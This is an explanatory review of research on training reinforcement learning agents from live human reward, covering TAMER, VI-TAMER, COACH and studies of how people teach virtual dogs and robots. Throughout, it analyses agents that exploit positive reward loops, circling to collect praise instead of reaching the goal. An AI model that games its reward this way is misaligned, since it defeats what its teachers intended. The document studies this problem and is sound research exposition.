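Because the maze had only 30 squares, Knox and Stone could check each finished reward model for loops with a total reward above zero. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3 per cent. Their 2014 article also gives 86.6 per cent in its preview of the results, which does not match the count. A robot that maximised its return at γ = 1 would avoid the goal under any of those 35 models.

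All ten models from the γ = 0 group contained a positive circuit, yet all ten robots in that group reached the goal five times. The circuits did no harm because a robot with γ = 0 considers only immediate reward and never adds up the reward around a circuit. The seven models without a circuit all came from teachers who gave much more punishment than reward, with a reward-to-punishment ratio below 0.63.

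Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found positive circuits in a different task that involved no learning algorithm. They asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that followed the path towards the house and doubled back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

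Most participants expected a dog to care about such a total. When asked, 92 per cent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They apparently did not consider how a dog with that preference would respond to the feedback they had just given.

A loop might be hard to notice when people judge separate dogs, so Ho and colleagues had 37 new people train a single dog over eight "days". The dog was scripted to improve gradually and to walk the six-step loop on the last day. This time 24 of the 37 gave the loop a positive total reward, with an average of 0.67. Rewards for correct steps shrank as training went on but stayed positive.

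The dog walked the loop only once, so the participants never had to deal with a dog that kept circling for treats. The maze teachers did have to deal with repeated circling, but of the 14 who taught robots at γ = 0.99 or 1, ten still left at least one positive circuit in the reward model at the end of the session. Some of them might have removed it with more time, since a session lasted at most 300 steps, or about four minutes.

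### The recommendation of 2012

In 2012, Knox and Stone concluded that designers should discount human reward heavily in tasks that end at a goal. They also suspected that γ = 0 would generally be best in common episodic tasks, with or without a goal. TAMER had already worked at γ = 0 in Tetris, pole balancing and a simplified version of football.

The two experiments support the narrower recommendation well. The broader one rests mostly on TAMER's successes, which show that γ = 0 can work but not that a somewhat higher γ would work less well. Knox and Stone acknowledged that more analysis was necessary, and that different instructions, key values or algorithms might change the results. They also remarked that if γ = 0 turned out to be ideal, "human reward" might need another name, because the signal would not behave like reward elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

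With heavy discounting, the teacher also can no longer specify only a goal. To keep γ high, designers would have to remove positive circuits some other way.

### Changing the reward instead of the discount factor

The teacher could break the circuit herself. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to do this with a dog that paces up and down the path. Its owner can reward it only when it enters the house, or punish it enough for turning back to offset the rewards for going forward. The first method gives the dog no guidance along the way, which is a problem if the dog has never found the house. The second requires the owner to balance her punishments against her rewards, and the maze study suggests that few people manage this unprompted.

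A designer could instead make every signal negative, for example by counting approval as −0.5 and disapproval as −1. Every loop would then lower the robot's total reward, so the robot would try to finish. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is good. Suppose the door is eleven moves away, and a pit three moves away also ends the episode. At γ = 1, eleven approved moves to the door total −5.5, while three disapproved moves into the pit total −3, so the robot heads for the pit.

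A smaller penalty for approved moves would fix this example. But if the penalty is zero, the robot has no reason to finish, because it can move back and forth between squares the teacher has approved or never judged without losing reward. The designer would have to choose a penalty that suits the length of the route and the distance to every possible failure before knowing what the teacher wants to teach.

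Knox and Stone later added such a pit to their maze, closer to the start than the goal was, and had people teach robots there at γ = 0.99. In the version that ended at the pit or the goal, they compared VI-TAMER with an algorithm that planned less thoroughly because it spent most of its calculations on squares near the robot. Significantly more of the less thorough planner's robots reached the goal ten times (p = 0.0365, with 14 and 16 teachers). Knox and Stone suspect that this planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. The result fits the mountain car agents whose performance collapsed as they learned, although poor planning would be a bad safeguard because it might also miss the goal.

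Another possibility is to pay the robot for having finished. Knox and Stone point out that an animal that completes an activity is normally free to earn reward from another one. If the robot received a payment c at every step after reaching the door, finishing would be worth

1 + γc/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is 1 + 99c. For this to exceed the loop's value of about 50, c has to be at least 0.49, which is close to the loop's average reward per step.

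The right value of c therefore depends on the teacher. In the first dog-training experiment, 17 of the 39 participants belonged to a group that tended to reward a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. If a teacher gave 1 for every such step, pacing up and down would be worth 100 at γ = 0.99, and c would have to be at least 1. Setting c to 0.5 would solve the problem for one teacher but not the other. The robot would also receive c after falling into the pit, unless the designer knew in advance which endings were failures.

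Knox and Stone noticed that sending the robot back to the start, and continuing to count its reward, is equivalent to giving it a reward equal to what it expects to receive by starting again. The size of that reward comes from the teacher's own rewards, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. They did not test a reward of fixed size.

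## Teaching a goal instead of a route: the same task without an end

If the robot returns to the start each time it goes through the door, and later reward still counts, it can still earn the teacher's approval after going through the door, on the next lap. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tested whether this change would let ordinary people train a far-sighted agent. They kept the maze, the two keys and the planning algorithm, VI-TAMER, from their study of the episodic task. Their later article on framing reports the same experiments and adds one with the mountain car models.

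### How VI-TAMER learns and plans

VI-TAMER learns a reward model as TAMER does, and uses value iteration to keep replanning over the whole maze. It credits each key press to the steps under way 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. The model has one feature for each of the maze's 30 squares. These features overlap slightly, so approval of a move on one square also slightly raises the predicted reward for the same move on neighbouring squares.

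The agent sweeps all 30 squares every 20 milliseconds and considers four possible moves on each, so it makes about 4,800 calculations between moves.

Suppose the model predicts 1 for going through the door and 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.99. The first sweep gives the square beside the door a value of 1. The second gives 0.99 to the square one move farther away, and so on. A square eleven moves from the door gets its value within eleven sweeps, which take less than a quarter of a second. The robot can therefore head for the door from across the room almost as soon as the model predicts a reward there.

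The agent's map also shows that the goal leads back to the start. Few practical tasks come with such a map or have so few states.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A teacher's general preference for approval acts roughly like a constant added to all her rewards. Suppose she adds c at every step. In a continuing task, the robot receives the extra c forever, whatever it does, so the return of every policy rises by

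c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Because the rise is the same for every policy, the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, a policy that finishes after n steps gains only

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

This amount grows with n, so a policy that never finishes gains the most. At γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the robot gains 1 by going through the door on the next step and 100 by staying in the room forever.

The robot is beside the door again, and the teacher gives 1 for every correct step and 0 for every wrong one. In the continuing version, going through the door earns 1 and leads to endless laps of correct steps, so it is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Stepping back and forth is still worth about 50. The table shows what happens at γ = 0.99 when the teacher adds 1 to every reward or subtracts 1 from it.

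| Reward for a correct step, wrong step | Episodic: finish | Episodic: back and forth | Continuing: finish | Continuing: back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 49.7 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 149.7 | 200 | 149.7 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −50.3 | 0 | −50.3 |

In the continuing version, finishing leads by about 50 in every row, but in the episodic version it leads only when the teacher gives no positive reward.

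At γ = 1, any endless stream of positive reward has infinite value, so the agent cannot rank one above another. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are 1 and 0, finishing is always worth more than twice as much as stepping back and forth.

However, the argument applies only when the teacher is equally generous at every step. Suppose she never punishes, and presses the approval key once for each of the first nine moves towards the door and three times for each of the last two, because she is pleased to see the robot get close. At γ = 0.99, a robot beside the door would earn about 136 from going through and walking further laps. It would earn about 149 from repeatedly stepping away for 0 and back for 3, so it would stay inside. If she punished each step away with −1, stepping back and forth would earn only about 99 and the robot would leave. Removing the end of the task therefore makes the teacher's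 job much easier, but some patterns of praise can still keep the robot from leaving.

Knox and Stone remark that the task could also be seen as episodic, with the agent tricked into treating it as continuing. The continuing version may be more realistic for a household robot, which usually has something else to do after delivering the coffee.

### The maze study without an end

Knox and Stone recruited 25 teachers for each of the five discount factors they had used before. They told the teachers they would later test how quickly each robot reached the water and pay 25 per cent more to the teachers of the best half. After exclusions, 20 teachers remained at γ = 0, 21 at 0.7, 20 at 0.9, and 23 each at 0.99 and 1.

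In this version of the task, success did not decline as γ rose towards 1. The robot reached the goal five times within 300 steps for 14 of the 20 teachers at γ = 0.9, 19 of the 23 at 0.99 (the highest rate of any group), and 12 of the 23 at 1. No two groups differed significantly, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.0574).

A moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 20, so the study does not prove that γ has no effect below 1. But as far as Knox and Stone knew, this was the first time people had consistently trained a far-sighted agent with live reward alone.

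Comparisons with the episodic study are less reliable because the two studies used different people at different times. The γ = 0 groups give some idea of how much this matters, since an agent that ignores future reward behaves identically in both versions of the task. Success at γ = 0 was somewhat lower in the continuing study, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.2890). If anything, the new teachers may have been slightly less skilled, which would make the good result at γ = 0.99 more convincing.

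In the episodic maze, the least successful robots had received the highest ratio of reward to punishment, but in the continuing maze, the more successful robots received the higher ratios at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9 (rank correlations above 0.595). The correlation was also positive at 0.99 and 1, but too weak to distinguish from chance. Among teachers whose robots fully succeeded, the ratio no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. A teacher could praise a far-sighted robot for doing well without giving it a reason to stay away from the goal.

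### Starting off the route, and with the route blocked

The robots succeeded about equally well at every γ below 1, so a designer has no reason yet to choose a far-sighted agent, which needs a map and much more computation. Knox and Stone therefore tested what else the robots had learned. They used only those that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps, and gave them no further teaching.

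They first started each robot from each of ten squares that were off the shortest route, and allowed it 100 steps to reach the goal. Robots trained at higher discount factors succeeded more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten squares.

Knox and Stone point out a confound in this result. Robots with some discount factors may have visited those ten squares more than others did during training. If the far-sighted robots had wandered more, their teachers would have had more chances to show them what to do there.

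In the other test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route by placing an obstacle two squares below the goal. They set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that had led into the blocked square, because the teacher had never judged those moves with an obstacle in the way. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, nine found another way to the goal within 100 steps. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or 0.7.

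The gap between 0.99 and 0.9 is unlikely to be due to chance (9 of 19 against 1 of 14, Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). The myopic robots could fail the way the earlier robot did when a cabinet blocked its path. If the teacher had punished every other move from a square beside the obstacle, bumping into it for a reward of 0 would be the best move left.

Knox and Stone think both tests support the idea that the far-sighted robots had learned about the goal itself. But a robot could pass them without learning that the goal was special. Suppose a teacher gives 1 for each move along her chosen route, with no extra reward at the door, and the robot starts three moves away from that route, where moves earn nothing. At γ = 0.99, repeating the route forever is worth 100 from the moment the robot joins it, so going to the route is worth about 97 and wandering is worth 0. The robot joins the route and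 reaches the door, although the teacher only rewarded it for following the route.

By the same reasoning, a robot could go around an obstacle, since the rest of the route and all later laps lie beyond it. Knox and Stone acknowledge that a teacher could plausibly give 1 for each move that follows her policy and −1 for every other move, and some participants described their strategy in roughly this way. To test whether the robot had learned the goal or the route, an experimenter could move the start so that the old route was no longer part of the best way to the goal, and see whether the robot returned to the old route.

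A far-sighted robot with a map recovered from a change that stopped every robot trained at γ = 0 or 0.7, and for a designer that result may matter more than the explanation. The explanation does matter for the larger hope that Knox and Stone draw from these tests, that an agent might find a policy far better than the teacher's, because an agent that has learned only a valuable route will go back to the teacher's route. The maze could not test this hope, because the teachers had steered the robot to the water three times before they began teaching, and most successful robots already took the shortest route.

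### Planning only near the robot

VI-TAMER can sweep through 30 squares 40 times in a step, but a robot in a real building could not do the same for every combination of position, obstacle and object. Common reinforcement learning algorithms instead do most of their calculations for states the agent can reach soon. The less thorough planner from the pit study, aVI-TAMER, also favors these states. Before adding the pit, Knox and Stone used it in the original maze to test whether people could still train a robot at γ = 0.99.

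aVI-TAMER simulates walks of 40 moves from the robot's current square and updates the values along them, instead of sweeping the maze. It chooses the walks with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method that had worked well in programs for the board game Go. It made a median of 589 updates per step, or about 15 simulated walks. A walk is more than long enough to reach the goal, which is 19 moves from the start. But there are about 275 billion sequences of 19 moves in this maze, so most simulated walks end somewhere else.

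In the continuing maze, 22 teachers taught the original planner and 19 taught the local one. The robot first reached the goal after an average of 93 steps (median 70) with the original planner and 272 steps (median 250) with the local one. Significantly fewer robots with the local planner reached the goal ten times within 450 steps (p = 0.0001).

The local planner also made fewer updates than the original's 4,800 per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference. Each extra move of exhaustive search quadruples the number of possible sequences, so even four times as many updates would extend that part of the search by less than one move.

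In their explanation, every square has a value of 0 before training. When the teacher gives mostly positive reward, the squares around the robot rise above 0 as the planner updates them. A distant square that no simulated walk has reached stays at 0. The robot then heads for the squares with higher values, which it already knows, and the planner updates those even more.

For example, suppose the robot has been pacing near the start at γ = 0.99 and earning an average of 0.5 per step, so the squares there are worth about 50. A planner that sweeps the whole maze gives a square eight unjudged moves before the return to the start a value of about 46, because those moves lead back to the squares near the start. A little punishment for pacing would then be enough to send the robot onward. The local planner may still give that square a value of 0, so the teacher has to overcome a gap of 50 instead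 of 4.

The constant-shift argument fails here even though the task has no end, because it applies to an agent that has worked out the true value of its options, which a local planner has not done. A constant added to every reward raises only the values that the planner has updated and leaves the rest at 0.

Recorded training sessions support this explanation. Knox and Stone replayed four of them through both planners and stopped each replay at the first step where the shortest route to the goal was the best one under the reward model. By then the reward model contained enough information to guide the robot to the goal, but the local planner had often not updated distant squares even once.

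Local planning also gives the teacher fewer chances to help, because she cannot approve of moves near the goal if the robot never goes there. As Knox and Stone put it, the robot needs to reach the goal to learn the predictions that might have led it there.

### Starting values and average reward

A standard remedy is to start with high predictions for everything, so that unfamiliar squares look attractive until the robot has tried them. Knox and Stone objected in 2013 that a robot exploring every square would repeatedly ignore its teacher's feedback, and that she might become frustrated and conclude it could not learn. They also pointed out that the reward model changes throughout training. If the robot raised its action values only once, the high values would not make it explore again when the model's predictions changed. If it reset them at every step, it would lose everything it had worked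 out about earlier, similar predictions.

In their later article, they were more hopeful about mild optimism, or about starting from an estimate of the average reward, but they left this for future work. In the example above, giving every square an initial value of 50 would remove most of the false advantage of the squares near the start.

*Reward Centering* (2024) proposes a related approach for programmed reward, which is to subtract the average reward received so far from each new reward. If rewards average 1, ordinary values include a common offset of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The agent has to learn this large number before it can detect the small differences between actions. Subtracting the average removes the offset, and the paper finds that this speeds up learning more as γ approaches 1.

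For a robot with a generous teacher, centering would keep the values of familiar squares near 0 on average, close to the value of squares the planner has not reached. It might therefore weaken the robot's preference for familiar squares without forcing it to explore everything. But a teacher may change how generous she is during a session, which would shift the average, so the method would need a trial with live teachers. It is also unsuitable for episodic tasks in general, because subtracting a constant from the rewards can change which policy is best.

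### Does removing the end still help a local planner?

Knox and Stone also had 18 people teach aVI-TAMER in the episodic maze at γ = 0.99. Overall performance was about the same as in the continuing maze, with p-values above 0.49 on all three of their measures, so removing the end of the task brought no clear gain with this planner.

Although the totals were similar, the two mazes differed in other ways. In the episodic maze, robots whose teachers gave a higher ratio of reward to punishment did worse (a rank correlation of −0.50), while in the continuing maze the ratio made no detectable difference. Robots in the episodic maze also seemed more likely to get worse after doing well. Of the nine that completed an early lap by the shortest route, seven later went back to a worse one, as did four of 11 in the continuing maze. The samples are small and the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.0923).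 Knox and Stone suspect that teachers become more generous after a perfect lap, which would do more harm in the episodic maze.

They also suspect that the episodic version has an offsetting advantage. If the episode can end only at the goal, a teacher can get the robot there by punishing everything it does, because finishing is the only way to stop the punishment. Few people would think of teaching this way, but some may try it after finding that praise makes their robot go in circles.

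The result was clearer in mountain car. Knox and Stone trained new agents with the 19 stored reward models from the earlier experiment, in a version where the car returned to a starting position after reaching the top. They used the same learning algorithm as before, which is also locally biased. The car reached the top sooner in the continuing version at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and all the differences were statistically significant. The difference grew from 4.7 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 to 153.3 at γ = 0.99.

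Still, the far-sighted cars did poorly. Average performance was best at γ = 0.7, where the car finished 8.4 steps sooner than at γ = 0, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.246). Performance fell steadily as γ rose further and was especially poor above 0.9. Removing the end prevented the complete failure seen in the episodic version, but γ = 0.99 was still not a good choice.

Knox and Stone treat this as another effect of local bias, but uneven praise could produce the same decline. Some of the 19 models may predict more reward per step for rocking between the hills than for a complete run to the top. With such a model, an agent that planned perfectly would keep rocking, even in the continuing version. Running an exact planner on the 19 models would show how much of the decline comes from imperfect planning and how much from the rewards.

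Unlike the maze robots' reward models, the cars' reward models came from sessions in which the car had reached the top many times, so they included feedback from the whole route. This may be why removing the task's end helped the locally biased car but not the locally biased maze robot.

### A pit close to the start

Knox and Stone's last study used the maze with the pit and compared both planners in both versions of the task, all at γ = 0.99. In the continuing version, reaching the goal or falling into the pit sent the robot back to the start.

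In the earlier example with only negative reward, the episodic robot chose the nearby pit over the door. In the continuing version, the robot goes to the door because the pit no longer stops the punishment. At γ = 0.99, with −0.5 for each approved move and −1 for each disapproved one, endless trips to the door are worth −50 and endless trips into the pit are worth −100. The designer does not have to specify in advance which ending is good.

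After exclusions, the original planner had 15 teachers in the continuing version and 16 in the episodic one, and the local planner had 14 in each. Knox and Stone again counted the robots that reached the goal ten times. They also compared how many laps the robots completed and how many steps they took to first reach the goal.

| Comparison | Reached the goal ten times | Laps completed | Time to first goal |
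|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner, continuing against episodic | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.0022 | p = 0.0128 |
| Continuing version, original planner against local | p = 0.2635 | p = 0.0574 | p = 0.0257 |
| Local planner, continuing against episodic | p = 0.4401 | p = 0.5823 | p = 0.4593 |

The original planner in the continuing version did better on all six measures in the first two rows. Knox and Stone call five of the six differences significant, but one of those has p = 0.0574, so only four meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

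The first row is the best evidence that removing the end of a task helps a far-sighted agent that plans well. Knox and Stone randomly assigned people within a single experiment, unlike in the comparison between the two earlier maze studies.

Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between the two versions for the local planner, since teachers could no longer succeed by punishing everything, but the bottom row shows no significant gap. The local planner did better in both versions than it had without the pit. They suggest this may be because a robot that went to the pit saw more of the maze and received feedback there, which could later help it find the goal. They are cautious about comparing the results with and without the pit because they come from different people at different times.

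### The advice of 2015

In their 2015 article on framing, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Knox and Stone make a broader recommendation than they did in 2012. If a teacher might want to teach a task with a goal, they write, the agent "should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing". The designer of a general-purpose robot cannot know what its owner will want to teach it, so the recommendation will usually apply.

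Knox and Stone suggested myopic learning for current applications, where local bias is probably unavoidable, and nonmyopic learning for research. They expected the greatest gains to come from nonmyopic agents in continuing tasks, but had no algorithm that could achieve those gains in a complex task.

This division matches their evidence. Myopic agents had already worked in several tasks, some with far more states than the maze. Far-sighted agents had succeeded only when they had a map, swept all 30 squares, and faced a task with no end. Their advice applies to agents whose only reward comes from a human.

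### Larger environments since 2015

The closest successor is GUIDE, which shows that live human feedback can help a far-sighted agent in an environment too large to sweep through every state. But Zhang and colleagues added the feedback to a programmed reward, and in the two maze tasks that reward also prevented positive circuits.

The teachers' ratings ran from −1 to 1, and the agent also received −1 for every step in the mazes. Even with the highest rating, a step that did not find the target earned at most 0, so no loop could earn a positive total. This amounts to making every signal negative, the remedy that Knox and Stone had rejected. It suited these tasks because they contained no pit, and the agent could not bring forward the only other ending, a 15-second time limit. GUIDE therefore does not show whether people could have trained the same agent with their ratings alone. Zhang and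 colleagues describe the tasks as moderately complex.

Work on comparisons has been larger in scale and has also removed the ends of tasks. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, and the agent learned from a reward model trained on their choices. In the Atari games, the researchers hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, which turned each game into "a single continuous episode". They did this because ending an episode when the agent dies gives it information about the task that no person has taught it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also hid lost lives and the ends of games.

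Removing the ends also has the benefit that Knox and Stone identified. When two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change which clip has the higher total, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. The constant could decide whether an agent in an episodic game tries to survive or to die quickly, but it does not change the best policy in a continuing game. The disadvantage is that dying is no longer a penalty in itself. When a program made the comparisons instead of human judges, the researchers replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn that penalty from the comparisons.

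These agents received their reward from a trained model instead of a person watching every move, which is hard to avoid when training takes so much experience. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), for example, used programmed rewards to train agents for 3 million steps in simulated robotics tasks and 5 million in Atari games. At the maze's pace of 800 milliseconds per step, 3 million steps would take a teacher about four weeks without a break, while sessions in the maze lasted at most six minutes.

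As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a far-sighted agent in a large environment on live human reward alone. A trial could use GUIDE's mazes without the programmed reward, in both episodic and continuing versions. A learned model of each teacher's ratings would take over when the teacher leaves. The constant-shift argument implies that the continuing version would do better if the agent learned accurate values. The experiments with aVI-TAMER give reason to doubt that it would learn them in the few minutes a teacher is willing to give.

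## What teachers mean by reward: COACH and studies of human teaching

In the maze and mountain car experiments, Knox and Stone changed how the agent used a teacher's reward. The right way to use a reward also depends on what the teacher meant by it. Adding up later rewards makes sense if she presses the approval key because the agent has reached something worth having. But if she is approving of the last move, she has probably already considered where it leads.

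### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, where 0 meant doing nothing.

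Each dog made three walks, and the feedback did not change its behavior. The dogs differed only on the first two walks. On the third, every dog behaved like an alright dog, so all participants judged the same first step. The last column of the table shows that step's advantage if the teacher values the good route at 0.8, the detour at 0.6 and the bad route at 0.1 (invented figures).

| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Advantage of the step |
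|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | −0.2 |

People tended to praise the step when the dog had been behaving badly and to punish it otherwise. The first group differed from both of the others (p < 0.01), whereas the three groups would have differed only by chance if people gave each action a fixed reward. Earlier researchers had noticed that teachers give less feedback as a learner improves. Fatigue could explain that decline, but it could not easily explain why people praised or punished the same step depending on the dog's earlier behavior.

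Advantage explains the change of sign because it compares an action with what the learner would otherwise do. It also matches what professional animal trainers learn to do deliberately. They reward a correct action less as it becomes a habit, and they reward large improvements more than small ones. They may also praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and punish it later.

However, the fit is only partial. A dog whose behavior had not changed should have received feedback near 0, but people punished it at least as much as one whose behavior had got worse. Perhaps they had already punished the detour twice and disliked seeing it again. The paper does not give the number of participants, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

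A longer experiment by Ho and colleagues in 2019 also conflicts with a pure advantage account. Forty-one people trained a dog that walked the correct route perfectly for seven "days" in a row. No action can improve on a perfect policy, so the highest possible advantage was 0. Rewards for correct steps along the way fell steadily, but they were still about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. People seem to reward improvement but also give some praise for being right.

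Ji and Chen (2025) address teachers' shifting ratings by comparing only ratings given within five seconds of each other. This also makes sense if feedback resembles advantage, because the agent's policy hardly changes in that time, so the teacher judges both pieces of behaviour against nearly the same policy.

### How COACH turns feedback into a change of policy

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse each step went than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if a person's feedback is already an advantage, the person can replace the critic.

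The policy π gives each action a probability, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. When the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, COACH changes θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(s,a)

The gradient ∇log π(s,a) is the direction that moves θ to make that action more probable, and α is the step size. Approval moves θ in that direction and disapproval moves it the opposite way. If f is 0, θ does not change.

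Suppose the robot has four possible moves on a square, each with its own θ, and the probability of a move is proportional to e^θ. All four start at θ = 0. The robot moves right and the teacher gives 1. For the chosen move the gradient is 1 minus its probability, and for every other move it is minus that move's probability. With α = 0.05, the value in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, the update is:

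| Move | Probability before | Gradient | Change in θ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0375 | 0.259 |
| Each of the others | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.0125 | 0.247 |

Once the robot moves right 90 per cent of the time, the same approval raises θ for that move by only 0.005. Praise for a habitual move therefore has little effect, even if the teacher always gives the same amount.

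General praise also does little. If the teacher gives 1 whatever the robot does, θ for the right move rises by 0.0375 when the robot moves right and falls by 0.0125 when it makes any of the other three moves. With all four moves equally likely, these changes cancel on average. More generally, COACH's average update stays the same when the teacher adds to the feedback any amount that doesn't depend on the action, so feedback equal to the action value Q works as well as feedback equal to the advantage. With either, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

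This guarantee assumes that the teacher knows the agent's current policy exactly. In practice she has to estimate it by watching.

### How far back one signal reaches

Because people react late, COACH applies feedback to the action the agent took d steps ago. It also keeps a running record of earlier gradients, called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇log π(s,a), for the state and action d steps ago

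θ ← θ + α · f · e

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of earlier actions fades. An action k steps further back receives the feedback with weight λᵏ.

The trace works like a discount factor, but it passes feedback back to earlier actions. If an action receives feedback f₀ and the following steps bring f₁, f₂ and so on, the action's total credit is f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …, which is the formula for the return with λ in place of γ. COACH is therefore myopic at λ = 0, apart from the allowance for reaction time. When λ is near 1, later feedback adds to an action's credit, so a loop of approved moves can become attractive again. General praise also no longer cancels out in a task that ends, because longer episodes contain more of it.

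MacGlashan and colleagues gave the teacher different buttons to choose how far back each signal reached. On their robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, feedback of 1 or −1 used λ = 0.95, so its influence halved about every 0.45 seconds. Feedback of 4 used λ = 0.9999, so its influence took nearly four minutes to halve and it rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session.

### Simulated teachers with different habits

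To compare algorithms under controlled conditions, MacGlashan and colleagues wrote programs that acted as teachers in an 8 by 5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same edge while avoiding the six squares between them. They tested COACH with λ = 0, a simplified TAMER, and Q-learning with γ = 0.99, a standard algorithm that counts later reward when learning action values. They ran each combination of teacher program and algorithm 99 times.

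| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for the goal, −1 for a forbidden square, 0 otherwise | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| The same, plus 1 for each correct action | Failed, because it avoided the end | Learned best | Learned slightly less well than TAMER |
| Advantage under the agent's current policy | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

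Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Only COACH could learn from all three kinds, although it needed a longer trace when the only praise came at the goal. TAMER tries to learn one fixed score per action, but advantage feedback changes as the agent learns: an action praised as an improvement gets 0 once the agent has adopted it.

TAMER's result in the bottom row may partly reflect the simplification. According to the paper's formula, the simplified agent adds each new signal to an action's score, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the teacher's rating. The simulated teacher could also read the agent's policy directly. The comparison shows what would happen if people gave advantages, but it isn't evidence that they do.

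### Five behaviours on a robot

The physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of the paper's co-authors trained it with a game controller to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three, including following the ball, but not the two that the teacher had built up from simpler parts.

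One of those two was going to the cylinder. The teacher first trained the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave a reward of 4. COACH's long trace credited the whole approach, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER's credit reached back less than a second, so it could not reward the whole approach.

The other behaviour was going back and forth between the two objects. TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while the teacher was training it on the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this forgetting in a simpler case, where a reward made the robot abandon the rewarded action. Suppose many rapid presses have taught the model to predict 5 for staying still, and it predicts 4.8 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the teacher approves with a single press, worth 1. With a step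 size of 0.1, the prediction for staying still falls to 4.6, so the robot moves forward. In COACH, approval of any size makes the action more likely.

The teacher was an expert who knew the algorithm and used training methods suited to it. The demonstration shows that COACH can work at speed on a real robot, but not that ordinary teachers would find it easier than TAMER. The robot also relied on image features that the researchers designed by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks and compared the new version with the original and with Deep TAMER in a 3D game.

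### Feedback as a message

COACH still treats feedback as a quantity, whereas Ho and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people use it as a message about which behaviour they want. A learner that reads feedback this way keeps a list of policies the teacher might have in mind and updates their probabilities:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback | policy)

Suppose the robot considers left and right equally likely to be correct on a square. It expects praise with probability 0.9 for a correct move and 0.1 for a wrong one. If it moves right and is praised, the probability that right is correct rises to 0.9, and a second round of praise raises it to about 0.99. Further praise barely changes this estimate, so the robot has no reason to go round in circles collecting it.

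Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built learners that treat feedback as communication and account for the teacher's habits, including what she means by silence. If a teacher praises 80 per cent of correct moves and punishes only 20 per cent of wrong ones, silence is four times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one, information that TAMER and COACH both discard.

Treating feedback as a message and treating it as a reward lead to different behaviour only if the learner gives enough weight to later feedback. At γ = 0, a reward-maximising dog also does whatever earned approval. The loops in the dog-training experiments are therefore some evidence of what people expected. In 2015, Ho and colleagues found that only one of 39 participants gave a pattern of feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

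The wording of the scale may have suggested a conversation. In 2019, Ho and colleagues gave two groups of 40 people different scales. One had only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other had only scolding and praise. They looked for loops that a dog would enjoy, judging by the participant's own answers. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created at least one such loop.

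They then ran three experiments in which 540 people taught learners that responded to the teaching. Each person had ten "days" to train a virtual dog or child. Some learners inferred the teacher's intended policy and others maximised reward. People successfully taught the whole task to the learners that inferred a policy. The four types of reward-maximising learner learned to stay on the path, but none consistently finished by going through the door.

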